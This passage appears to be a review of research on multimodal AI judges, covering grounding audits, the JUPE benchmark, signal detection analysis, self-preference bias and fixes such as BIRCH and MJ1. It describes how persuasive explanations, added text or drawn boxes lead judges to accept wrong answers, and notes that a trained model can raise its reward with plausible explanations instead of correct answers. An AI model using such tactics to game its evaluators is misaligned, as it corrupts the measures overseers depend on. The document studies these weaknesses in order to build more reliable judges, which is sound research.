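| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

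Every judge had a higher detection rate than grounding score on both of the larger sets. On those sets, the typical judge responded to only 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

A judge can have a low rate of missed edits without being good. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed about as few edits as Gemini 3.5 Flash because it had fewer correct readings to begin with, and its detection rate was 24 points lower.

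The averages also give the 16 MathVista charts the same weight as the 104 HallusionBench items. Gemini 3.5 Flash missed none of the edits to the ScienceQA maps, 11% of those on ChartQA and about 39% of those on HallusionBench. Weighting each set by its size raises the model's overall miss rate from 14% to just over 20%.

Testing a judge with a blank image can overstate how much it relies on the image. On ChartQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 95% of cases when the chart was blank, but in 35% when another image replaced the chart and in only about 8% when an edit made the false claim true. On average, the four general-purpose proprietary judges changed their verdicts more often with a blank image than with a wrong one (77% against 57%), although GPT-4o did not. The four general-purpose open judges changed theirs less often with a blank image, on average (24% against 41%).

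In *MM-JudgeBias*, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more to swapped images than to blank ones. The choice of replacement may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues picked unrelated images from many sources, whereas swapping two ChartQA images may replace one bar chart with another. A swap between similar images is harder to notice, so it is a stricter test.

### False alarms

A developer who relied on the grounding score alone might reject a judge that does read images. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for cases where the grounding score was below 0.20 but the detection rate was above 0.5, the most a judge could reach without the image. They found six such cases among the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, and call them all "certified false alarms".

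Only two of the six detection rates differ clearly from 0.5. One is Claude Sonnet 4.5's on HallusionBench, where it had a detection rate of 0.71 and a grounding score of 0.19. The other four rates were between 0.51 and 0.58, which is within sampling error of 0.5 for sets of this size.

The other is Llama 3.2 Vision on ScienceQA. Each item is a map of the United States with one state highlighted, and the question asks for that state's capital. Llama scored the true explanation above the false one for all 22 maps, a detection rate of 1.00. But its grounding score was 0.00, and its verdict stayed the same when the map was blank or came from another question.

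By the formula, Llama missed every edit, but its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 after the edit. (A fall is the right response only if these scores are for the explanation that was true before the edit and false after it.) Individual scores rarely crossed the threshold between a positive and a negative verdict, so the change did not count. As with the coarse scores discussed earlier, the reaction was too small to show up in the result. "Missed edits" can therefore include edits that the judge detected.

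The detection rate can also mislead if the text reveals the planted error. In an early version of the ScienceQA test, judges detected almost every error without seeing the map, because the false capital was rarely one of the four options in the question. After Khanbayov and Kurban corrected this, the set shrank from 48 maps to 22, and detection without the map fell to between 36% and 64%. A developer who copies the method should also run the detection test without images.

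### How far the audit can be trusted

The formula depends on strong assumptions, and some of them failed. For example, it assumes that the judge applies the same standard to the true and the false explanation. But on MathVista, three of the four open judges that Khanbayov and Kurban checked gave about 7 to 9 points to correct explanations ending in "yes" and only 3 to 5 to equally correct ones ending in "no".

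Another is that a judge that misreads the original never happens to read the planted false value. That cannot hold when only two answers are possible, as on HallusionBench and MathVista. Suppose that a judge reads 80% of both the original and the edited images correctly, with independent errors. Its verdict changes after the edit if it reads both images correctly or misreads both:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

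The judge's detection rate is 0.80, so the formula gives 12% missed edits even though the judge reads both kinds of image equally well. This problem does not explain Gemini 3.5 Flash's result on HallusionBench. Its detection rate there is 0.94, so it misread at most 6% of the originals, which could move the 39% estimate by at most 6 points in either direction.

The explanation that judges fail to see the edits also lacks direct support. If it were right, larger edits should be easier to notice. Khanbayov and Kurban redrew the bars in ChartQA at several heights and found no such trend for three of four open judges, and a statistically significant but tiny one for the fourth, Llama.

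The audit has other limits. The two small sets have only 16 and 22 items, and most of the judges are older models. No judge saw the same case twice, so the audit does not measure how much verdicts vary between identical runs. It also leaves out GQA, a set of everyday photographs, because only 70% of the edits there passed human review, short of the required 95%. For ChartQA and HallusionBench, people checked 50 edits in each set and found them all valid.

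The authors made one prediction in advance, that the grounding score of a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, would not exceed its detection rate on any of the four sets. The prediction was correct. On ChartQA, however, the judge scored only 0.04 for grounding and 0.21 for detection, so the correct prediction is weak evidence that the judge reads charts well.

Neither measure reliably predicted how well a judge chooses among several explanations. On ChartQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest detection rate of all nine judges, 0.21, but it picked an explanation with a visual error only 11% of the time, the best result among the eight judges tested on this task. VisualPRM-8B had a detection rate of 0.69 but picked an explanation with a visual error 42% of the time. Claude must have made many of its correct choices between explanations it rated equally or almost equally.

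### Not looking, misreading and underweighting

A judge can accept a false claim about an image for three different reasons:

- It does not look. Its verdict rests on the text and would be the same with any image.
- It misreads. It checks the chart but takes a bar at 20 to be at 30.
- It underweights the image. It reads the bar correctly but accepts the claim anyway, for example because the answer is well argued.

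In one example of underweighting, Lee and colleagues took a question about whether the figures in a financial report added up to its stated total, and replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge wrote that the image was unrelated but that this did not affect the task, and assessed only whether the answer was consistent with itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a milder version of the same failure on the FOCUS benchmark, where it sometimes described an error without lowering the score.

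A tester can separate misreading from the other two failures by asking the judge what the image shows, without showing it the answer. Suppose a judge accepts 40 of 100 false claims. When asked about those 40 images, it misreads 25 and reads 15 correctly. Misreading probably explains most of the 25. In the other 15, the judge could read the detail but either did not use it or gave it too little weight. If its explanation mentions the contradiction in 5 of the 15, those are clear cases of underweighting.

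The remaining 10 are harder to classify. A correct reading shows that the judge can see the detail when asked, but not that it did so while judging. A small fall in the score, or in the probability of a positive verdict, would suggest that the image had some influence, while no change even with a swapped image would suggest that it had none.

Khanbayov and Kurban asked four open judges to read the details directly, but on ScienceQA the readings did not match the formula's assumptions. They attribute the discrepancy, which was 0.86 for Llama and 0.50 for InternVL3, to the verdict threshold. The studies they cite differ on whether models more often misread the image or fail to use what they see. One found that leading models missed an edit even with both images side by side, which suggests misreading. Others found that models took in the relevant part of the image but did not use it. The grounding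 score cannot distinguish these failures because the verdict stays the same in both cases.

### How well do current models see?

Models should misread images less often as they improve, but they still do it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, though some questions are text only. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

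The questions come in groups of four close variants. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer all four variants correctly on every try, the average score of the five best models fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

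Small error rates matter for judges because a single answer can contain many visual claims. If a judge reads each detail correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would read every detail in a ten-claim caption correctly only 74% of the time. The exam may make models look slightly worse than they would on ordinary images, because each group of questions began with one that at least one of five slightly older models had gotten wrong.

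Harder tests give much lower scores. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with questions that three people had all answered correctly and removed those that were too easy for models, which left 2,876. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6% of them in at least one of three tries. It reached 82.5% on structured material such as charts and 27.5% on counting. The risk therefore depends on the task, and a judge that reads charts well may still accept a wrong count. These figures don't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary image, because the selection favours difficult ones.

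*M2-Verify* is closer to judging, because the model has to decide whether a figure and its caption support a claim. On medical claims, the best score was 85.8% for the simplest alterations but 61.6% for those that moved a finding to a neighbouring part of the body. GPT-4o mini did best on medical claims and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on general science, but both are older and smaller than today's leading models. The task is hard for people too. When Ansari and colleagues had experts check medical claims without seeing the labels, two experts agreed only 65.4% of the time.

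## What makes a judge accept a claim that the image contradicts?

Judges often accept a claim that the image contradicts if it comes with a plausible explanation. In an October 2026 test of 14 multimodal judges, adding an ordinary explanation to wrong answers cut the share that the judges rejected from 42% to about 29%. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judges also tend to overrate captions that they wrote themselves, and superficial changes to a generated image can raise its score.

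### The same answer with different explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JUPE, a benchmark that keeps the image, question and answer the same and changes only the explanation. Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly. JUPE also has 70 easy questions, for which GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers.

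The judges had no reference answer. They chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues counted the lower two as rejections. Each judge saw the answers without an explanation and then with five kinds of text:

- **Plain:** a justification of the answer in 80 to 100 words. For a chart of GDP per capita, one such text points out that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's just above it, so Ethiopia is second lowest.
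- **Reasoning:** the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with its answer.
- **Persuasion:** a rewrite of that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts.
- **Empty:** general remarks about key visual elements and relative proportions that would fit any image.
- **Mismatched:** reasoning about a different question from the same field.

The results use two rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. A good judge has a high CRR and a low IRR. Some results, in percent:

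| Judge | CRR, no explanation | CRR, plain | IRR, no explanation | IRR, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 33.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 46.9 | 21.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Average of 14 judges | 42.4 | 29.7 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

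The eight open judges lost about 20 points of CRR on average. Four of the six proprietary judges lost 4 to 13 points, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers than before. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept that answer in 36% to 39% of cases. Empty text had the same effect in 10% of cases, a rough estimate of how often verdicts change for no good reason.

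Rejection rates are low partly because the questions are hard. When the judges answered the questions themselves, they were right only 52% of the time on average. In a small human audit, about 7% of the reference answers were wrong, so the judges may have been right to accept a few of the answers marked wrong.

Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification. It lowered the average CRR to 29.9%, and the amount of rhetoric in a technique did not correlate with its effect. But the rewrites had to keep the original evidence and add no invented visual details, so the techniques mostly changed the tone. A persuader who could make up evidence might be more effective.

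### Signal detection theory

A judge that rejects fewer wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more likely to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, distinguishes between these two changes.

The theory assumes that a judge forms an impression of how well each answer is supported. The impressions of right answers follow a bell curve, and those of wrong answers follow another curve of the same width, centred lower down. The judge accepts every answer above a certain point, its acceptance threshold. Two numbers describe the judge:

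d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ × [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Because the judge rejects everything below the threshold, z(CRR) is the threshold's distance above the centre of the wrong answers, and z(IRR) is its distance above the centre of the right ones. The difference, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres and measures discrimination. The average, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting.

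Gemma 3-12B gives these values:

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 45 of 96 | 21 of 96 |
| Right answers rejected | 24 of 84 | 9 of 84 |
| z(CRR) | −0.078 | −0.776 |
| z(IRR) | −0.566 | −1.242 |
| d′ | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| c | −0.32 | −1.01 |

The model's discrimination stayed almost the same, but its threshold fell by 0.69. A d′ of 0.49 is low, since it corresponds to a C-statistic of 0.63 and guessing gives 0.5.

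If a judge rejects all or none of the answers in a group, z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

Across the 14 judges, the average changes from the no-explanation test were:

| Text added | CRR | IRR | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
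| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

There is strong evidence that the threshold fell for all three plausible explanations, and 12 of the 14 judges showed this fall. The evidence on discrimination is weaker. For plain explanations, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The judges' average d′ without explanations was about 0.61, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of more than 40%.

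### Why the threshold moves

The empty and mismatched texts show that the content of an explanation matters. Empty text slightly raised the threshold for accepting an answer, so the presence of an explanation alone does not make judges more lenient. Mismatched reasoning made every judge much stricter, and they rejected more than half of the right answers. The prompt asked only whether the final answer was correct, so reasoning about another image should have made no difference.

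These results suggest that judges treat an explanation as evidence for the answer. Cai and colleagues describe the effect as a lower standard for acceptance, but the formulas cannot distinguish this from an increase in how well supported the answers seem. If an explanation makes right and wrong answers look better supported by the same amount, both curves move up and c falls exactly as it would if the judge had lowered its standard.

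The results for mismatched reasoning also show that accuracy can be misleading. Accuracy estimated from the average rates was about 61% with mismatched reasoning and 58% without any explanation. The judges had been too lenient and more than half of the answers were wrong, so accuracy rose when the judges rejected more answers, both correct and incorrect.

The two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, differ from each other. Gemini's threshold rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with plausible explanations and by the same amount with empty text, so the support in the explanations seems to have had no effect on it. Mismatched reasoning also affected Gemini less than it affected any other judge. Luna discriminated better with explanations. Its d′ rose from 0.17 to 0.67 with plain explanations, but it also rose by 0.29 with empty text, so useful content can't explain the whole gain. Part of the gain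 may also be chance, because a single judge's d′ has a standard error of about 0.2 with this many answers.

Luna was also not immune elsewhere. On 120 questions about objects in everyday photographs, plain explanations lowered its CRR from 75.0% to 70.8%.

### What the image contributes

Cai and colleagues repeated the test on 11 judges with a blank image. Average rates, in percent:

| | CRR, real image | CRR, blank image | IRR, real image | IRR, blank image |
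|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.6 | 59.9 | 25.9 | 54.3 |
| Plain explanation | 25.7 | 37.1 | 12.8 | 29.6 |

The judges rejected wrong answers 17 percentage points more often than right ones when they saw the real image, but only 6 points more often when they saw a blank one. Their d′ was also lower with the blank image in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation, so the judges do use the image. But even with a blank image, which gave the judges nothing to check an explanation against, a plain explanation raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 40% to 63%.

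Judges can accept a false claim even when they can answer the question correctly themselves. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly, but they rejected only 83.7% of deliberately wrong answers presented without explanations and about 77% of those presented with persuasive ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet it accepted 14% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 20% with one.

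These errors probably occur because the judge ignores the image or gives it too little weight, which Park and colleagues call perceptual judgment bias. Misreading the image can't easily explain them. A related fault is informativeness bias, a preference for answers that contain more information even when the image contradicts them.

### Explanations also rescue right answers

Explanations can also prevent mistakes. The judges rejected 23.3% of correct answers that came without an explanation and 12.6% of those that came with a plain one. Answers from real models are correct more often than those in JUPE, so the benefit of explanations could outweigh the harm.

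On accuracy, the reply is correct. If JUPE's average rates applied to 1,000 answers of which 200 were wrong, plain explanations would have these effects:

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 115 | 141 |
| Right answers accepted | 614 | 699 |
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 15.8% | 16.7% |

Accuracy rises by 6 points, and the accepted answers are only slightly worse as a group. The break-even point is reached when about 46% of the answers in a set are wrong.

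But a judge that accepted all 1,000 answers would have an accuracy of 80%, better than either column. A lenient judge can score well on accuracy when most answers are right, although the purpose of a judge is usually to catch the wrong ones. In this example, explanations do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 3.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it easily could be with medical images. The judges were also too lenient even without explanations. Their average rates in that case correspond to a c of about −0.46, and plain explanations moved it to −0.84, further from neutral.

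The shift also makes comparisons unfair. A model that explains its answers will have more of them accepted than an equally accurate model that doesn't explain them, which inflates its reported accuracy. In reward training, a model can increase its reward by writing plausible explanations without getting more answers right.

### Warnings and other instructions

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the instructions for ten of the judges. Average rates with persuasive explanations, in percent:

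| Instruction | CRR | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation | 40.2 | 22.5 |
| None | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4 | 14.3 |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 |

Asking for caution worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points lost. Warning the judge about the explanation did almost nothing.

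The effect of the cautious instruction varied greatly between judges. It raised Gemma 3-12B's CRR from 25.8% to 48.5%, higher than without any explanation, but it also raised the IRR from 9.8% to 24.8%. These rates give a d′ of 0.64 both before and after, so the instruction moved the threshold without changing discrimination. For InternVL3.5-8B, it lowered the CRR by about one percentage point. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that decide whether to refuse unsafe requests.

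The test of having judges solve the question first was weak because they had little or no room to work out their own answer. They could output only a letter, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting.

In a separate test, six open judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Adding a plain explanation to wrong answers raised their average rating by 11.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 14.1 points when the judges didn't reason first. But reasoning also led the judges to rate wrong answers higher even without an explanation, so wrong answers with explanations averaged 73.4 with reasoning and 69.6 without it. Nobody has shown whether this also holds for the strongest proprietary models at high reasoning settings, and JUPE includes no Claude model.

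The format of the answer also matters. The same judges raised their ratings of wrong answers by 22.7 points when the explanation and the answer formed a single response, as they do in most real output.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that poor discrimination and a misplaced threshold need different remedies. A developer can correct a threshold by changing the cut-off, but this can't raise a judge's d′. For example, the judges called 41% of the wrong answers with plain explanations "definitely correct", so accepting only that verdict would have raised the average CRR from 30% to 59%, though it would also have rejected more right answers. The right cut-off depends on the judge and on how candidates present their answers, so the developer needs labelled examples in the same format. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, is a poor substitute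 for changing the cut-off because it affects both discrimination and the threshold.

### Judges that prefer their own text

In JUPE, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each rejected a smaller share of their own wrong answers than of the other's. GPT-5.4 mini rejected only 17.7% of its own, the lowest CRR in JUPE, and 28.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 31.2% of its own and 40.6% of GPT-5.4 mini's. The samples are small, but a much larger study of captions found the same tendency.

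Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. All 12 models then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

A high score for a model's own captions does not prove bias, because the judge may be generous to everyone or the captions may be good. The method, Philautia-Eval (from the Greek for self-love), removes both explanations:

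1. Average each judge's scores for each model's captions.
2. For each judge, subtract its overall average and divide by its standard deviation. This removes differences in generosity, which were large. DeepSeek-VL2's scores averaged 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Molmo-7B's averaged 0.490.
3. For each model's captions, do the same across the 12 judges. This removes differences in quality.

The result shows how much a judge's rating of a model's captions differs from the other judges' ratings. All 12 models rated their own captions higher than the average judge did, both with and without references. If each model were equally likely to rate its own captions above or below the average, all 12 would rate them above it about once in 4,000 tries. Without references, self-preference ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84.

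These numbers measure how far a judge departs from the other judges, not points on the rating scale. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3, which a judge reaches when it disagrees and the other 11 are unanimous. InternVL2.5-8B, at 3.03, therefore stood out from the other judges, but its captions may have gained only a little in actual score.

References did not reliably reduce self-preference. They lowered GPT-4o's from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. Some judges also favoured related models. LLaVA-1.5 overrated two of its successors, which reuse parts of its design or training data. Four models built on Qwen language models favoured one another in 9 of 12 combinations, but that could easily be chance.

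Koyama and colleagues suggest that a model favours text it would have been likely to write. Another explanation is that a model repeats its own visual mistakes. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges scored this caption below their averages, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.0. It may have favoured the wording, or it may have mistaken the wood for beehives again. The study cannot show which explanation is right, and it compares judges only with each other, because no person scored these captions.

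Combining judges reduced the bias. An ensemble of five models, with weights fitted to human ratings of other captions, had preferences ranging from −0.90 to 0.67 across the 12 models' captions. The −0.90 was for one of its own members, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose captions it undervalued. The ensemble agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o alone did, slightly better on one set of captions and slightly worse on another, but it requires running five models. Choosing a judge that is unrelated to any of the candidates is another precaution, and it takes less compute.

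### Changes to the image that raise scores

In text-to-image tasks, changes to the generated image can directly influence the judge's verdict. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* on 500 generated images of people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. To vary how well the images matched the original prompts, they changed details in some prompts before generating the images, for example asking for four flamingos instead of three.

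They then altered each image's lighting, framing or appearance, or added text or markings to it. None of this was meant to make the image match its prompt better. Eight judges scored the images before and after these changes.

The effects were largest on older judges. GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05 with the most effective change, and LLaVA-1.5's score for animals rose from 0.83 to 1.74. GPT-4.1's largest rise was 0.25 points. One kind of added text raised every judge's scores for every type of image.

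Most of the other changes had small effects. GPT-4o's average score rose in 23 of the 34 combinations of change and image type, but random variation alone would produce a rise in about 17. The study reports only average scores, so it doesn't show whether the judges became more lenient towards all images or worse at telling good ones from bad.

Instructions didn't help here either. With the standard prompt, the seven main changes raised GPT-4.1 mini's scores by an average of 5.2%. The average rise was 5.4% when the model was told to disregard superficial changes and 5.3% when it was asked to reason step by step.

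Comparing images in pairs did not remove the problem. Hwang and colleagues generated a second set of images from the same prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini compare the two sets in both orders. For four of the five image types, the first set won no more often than the second. After the researchers applied the most effective change to the first set, it won more often in all four.

Markings can also lead judges to accept a false claim about a real photograph. In the JUPE test on everyday photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5% of those that came with a plain one. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, and told the judges that the box was visual evidence for the answer, the rejection rate fell to 50.3%. Boxes around the correct objects barely helped, lowering the IRR from 4.0% to 3.6%. A developer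 whose candidates can draw on images should therefore show the judge the original image as well.

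## Can a judge be made to check the image before it decides?

Developers can get a judge to check the image more carefully. The simplest method, which needs no training, is to have the judge correct both answers against the image before comparing them. When GPT-4o did this, its agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. Two other methods train the judge, one to check each claim against its own description of the image and the other to rank answers with planted visual errors. All three rely on the judge's own reading of the image, so they usually won't correct a detail that it misreads. Zooming in helps some models but not others.

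### A preference for the fuller answer

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had judges compare pairs of answers with and without the image. Seeing the image raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.5% on a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and from 57.9% to 61.1% on VL-RewardBench. Among six judges, the largest gain on either benchmark was 4.0 points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without the image on Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

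Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness bias, the preference for fuller answers. In one of their examples, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer said the name was not visible, and the other gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, but when asked the question directly, the same model answered that the image does not show the name.

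To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They then compared the judges' accuracy on pairs where people preferred that answer and pairs where people preferred the other one. Results on the 2024 benchmark, in percent:

| Judge | Fuller answer is better | Fuller answer is worse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
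| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 |

People preferred the fuller answer in 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always picked it would score 68% without seeing any image. None of the eight judges in the study's main test did better. The image therefore contributes little partly because, in this benchmark, the text alone is usually enough to pick the right answer. Pairs in which the fuller answer is worse may also be harder, which would explain some of the gap.

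Length explains only part of the bias. Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers without adding information, then kept the pairs whose lengths differed by at most about five words. GPT-4o's gap on those pairs was still 44.6 points.

### Correcting the answers first

BIRCH, the method that Zou and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image. It removes claims that the image does not support and notes why.
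2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

For example, an answer calls the aircraft in a photograph a Boeing 747. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that nobody can confirm the exact model from the picture. The anchor keeps the answer's correct details, so in the last step the judge can object to "Boeing 747" without penalising the rest.

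Zou and colleagues compared BIRCH with ordinary judging and with a simpler method, in which the judge answers the question itself and uses its own answer as a reference. Accuracy on the 2024 benchmark, in percent:

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Own answer as reference | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 65.3 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
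| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

BIRCH scored between 2.6 and 9.8 points higher than ordinary judging for all eight judges on both benchmarks. The gains were smaller for models with weak vision, which find fewer errors to correct.

The judge's own answer is a poor reference because it leaves out details that the candidates mention. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified a car only as a Volkswagen in its reference, then marked down an answer that called the car electric or hybrid, although the photograph showed a charging cable. Solving the question first also did little for the judges in JUPE. Having the judge write a caption first did not help much either. Like BIRCH, writing a reference answer or a caption needs an extra call, so the extra call alone does not explain BIRCH's gain.

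About two-thirds of GPT-4o's gain came from pairs in which the fuller answer was worse, and the rest came from pairs in which it was better. When the fuller answer was worse, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% it would get by guessing. Before the test, Zou and colleagues corrected benchmark labels that they considered wrong. This may have favoured BIRCH if they mostly noticed labels under which an answer with visual errors was preferred.

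### Checking one claim at a time

Kumar, Feng and Tang designed MJ1 for a different cause of the same problem. They argue that a model pays less attention to the image as it writes more text, and the score comes last. MJ1 therefore describes the images at the start and refers back to the description:

1. Describe what the images show.
2. Split each response into claims that can be checked.
3. Mark each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the description.
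4. Compare the responses on criteria such as accuracy and completeness.
5. Give each response a different score from 1 to 10.

Suppose a chart shows turnout rising from 40% to 45%, and a well-written answer reports a rise from 40% to 55%. The judge records 40% and 45% in its description of the chart. It then splits the answer into claims about the starting and final values, accepts the starting value and rejects the final one. The judge has therefore recorded the error before it considers how well the answer is written.

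Training started with worked examples of this format and continued with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

reward = format (0 to 0.2) + correctness (0 or 1) + consistency (0 or 1)

The judge earns the correctness point if it gives the better response the higher score. For the consistency point, the training program swaps the two responses, along with the labels "A" and "B" in the judge's description, claims and checks. It then deletes the evaluation and scores, and the judge writes them again. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same response. Before Kumar, Feng and Tang added this reward, the model picked response A about twice as often as response B. Afterwards, it picked them nearly equally often.

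The consistency point is stronger evidence that the judge is free of position bias than that it has read the image correctly. The swap keeps the judge's description and only changes its labels, so a false description can pass. Kumar, Feng and Tang acknowledge that a judge could in principle earn the point with coherent text that does not depend on the image.

They tested the prompt separately on the untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, using 500 pairs from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Compared with open-ended reasoning, the five steps raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. The visual reasoning gain is only eight or nine pairs and could be due to chance.

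The same prompt gave accuracy close to chance when the images were blank or wrong. That suggests the model used the images, but the test is easy to pass on editing tasks, where the candidates are images and blank ones leave the model nothing to judge. GroundJudge's edits would be a stricter test.

Training raised the model's average on the full benchmark by 18.5 points, to 77.0%. The prompt alone added only 2 to 4 points, so most of the improvement came from training on about 70,000 examples. Comparing this judge with one trained on the same data without the claim checks would show how much the checks contribute.

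### Training on planted visual errors

Park and colleagues separate two causes of perceptual judgment bias, a judge's failure to penalise answers that contradict the image. They had judges compare a correct answer with a copy in which only visual details were wrong. When a judge failed to prefer the correct answer, they asked it the original question directly. If it also got that wrong, they blamed its perception. If it got the question right, they concluded that it had relied on the answer's text instead of what it could see. Results in percent:

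| Judge | Correct | Error with a wrong direct answer | Error with a right direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after their training | 85.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The training data started with correct answers from an existing dataset. A strong model such as GPT-5 listed up to six visual details that mattered for each answer, such as counts, colours and positions, and then wrote two wrong versions. The first changed visual details but kept the reasoning intact, and the second also broke the reasoning. A filter discarded any version that still reached the right answer.

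Suppose a picture contains six objects, two of them blue, and the question asks how many are not blue:

- **Correct:** there are 6 objects and 2 are blue, so 6 − 2 = 4.
- **Visual error:** there are 7 objects and 2 are blue, so 7 − 2 = 5.
- **Visual and reasoning error:** there are 7 objects and 2 are blue, so 7 + 2 = 9.

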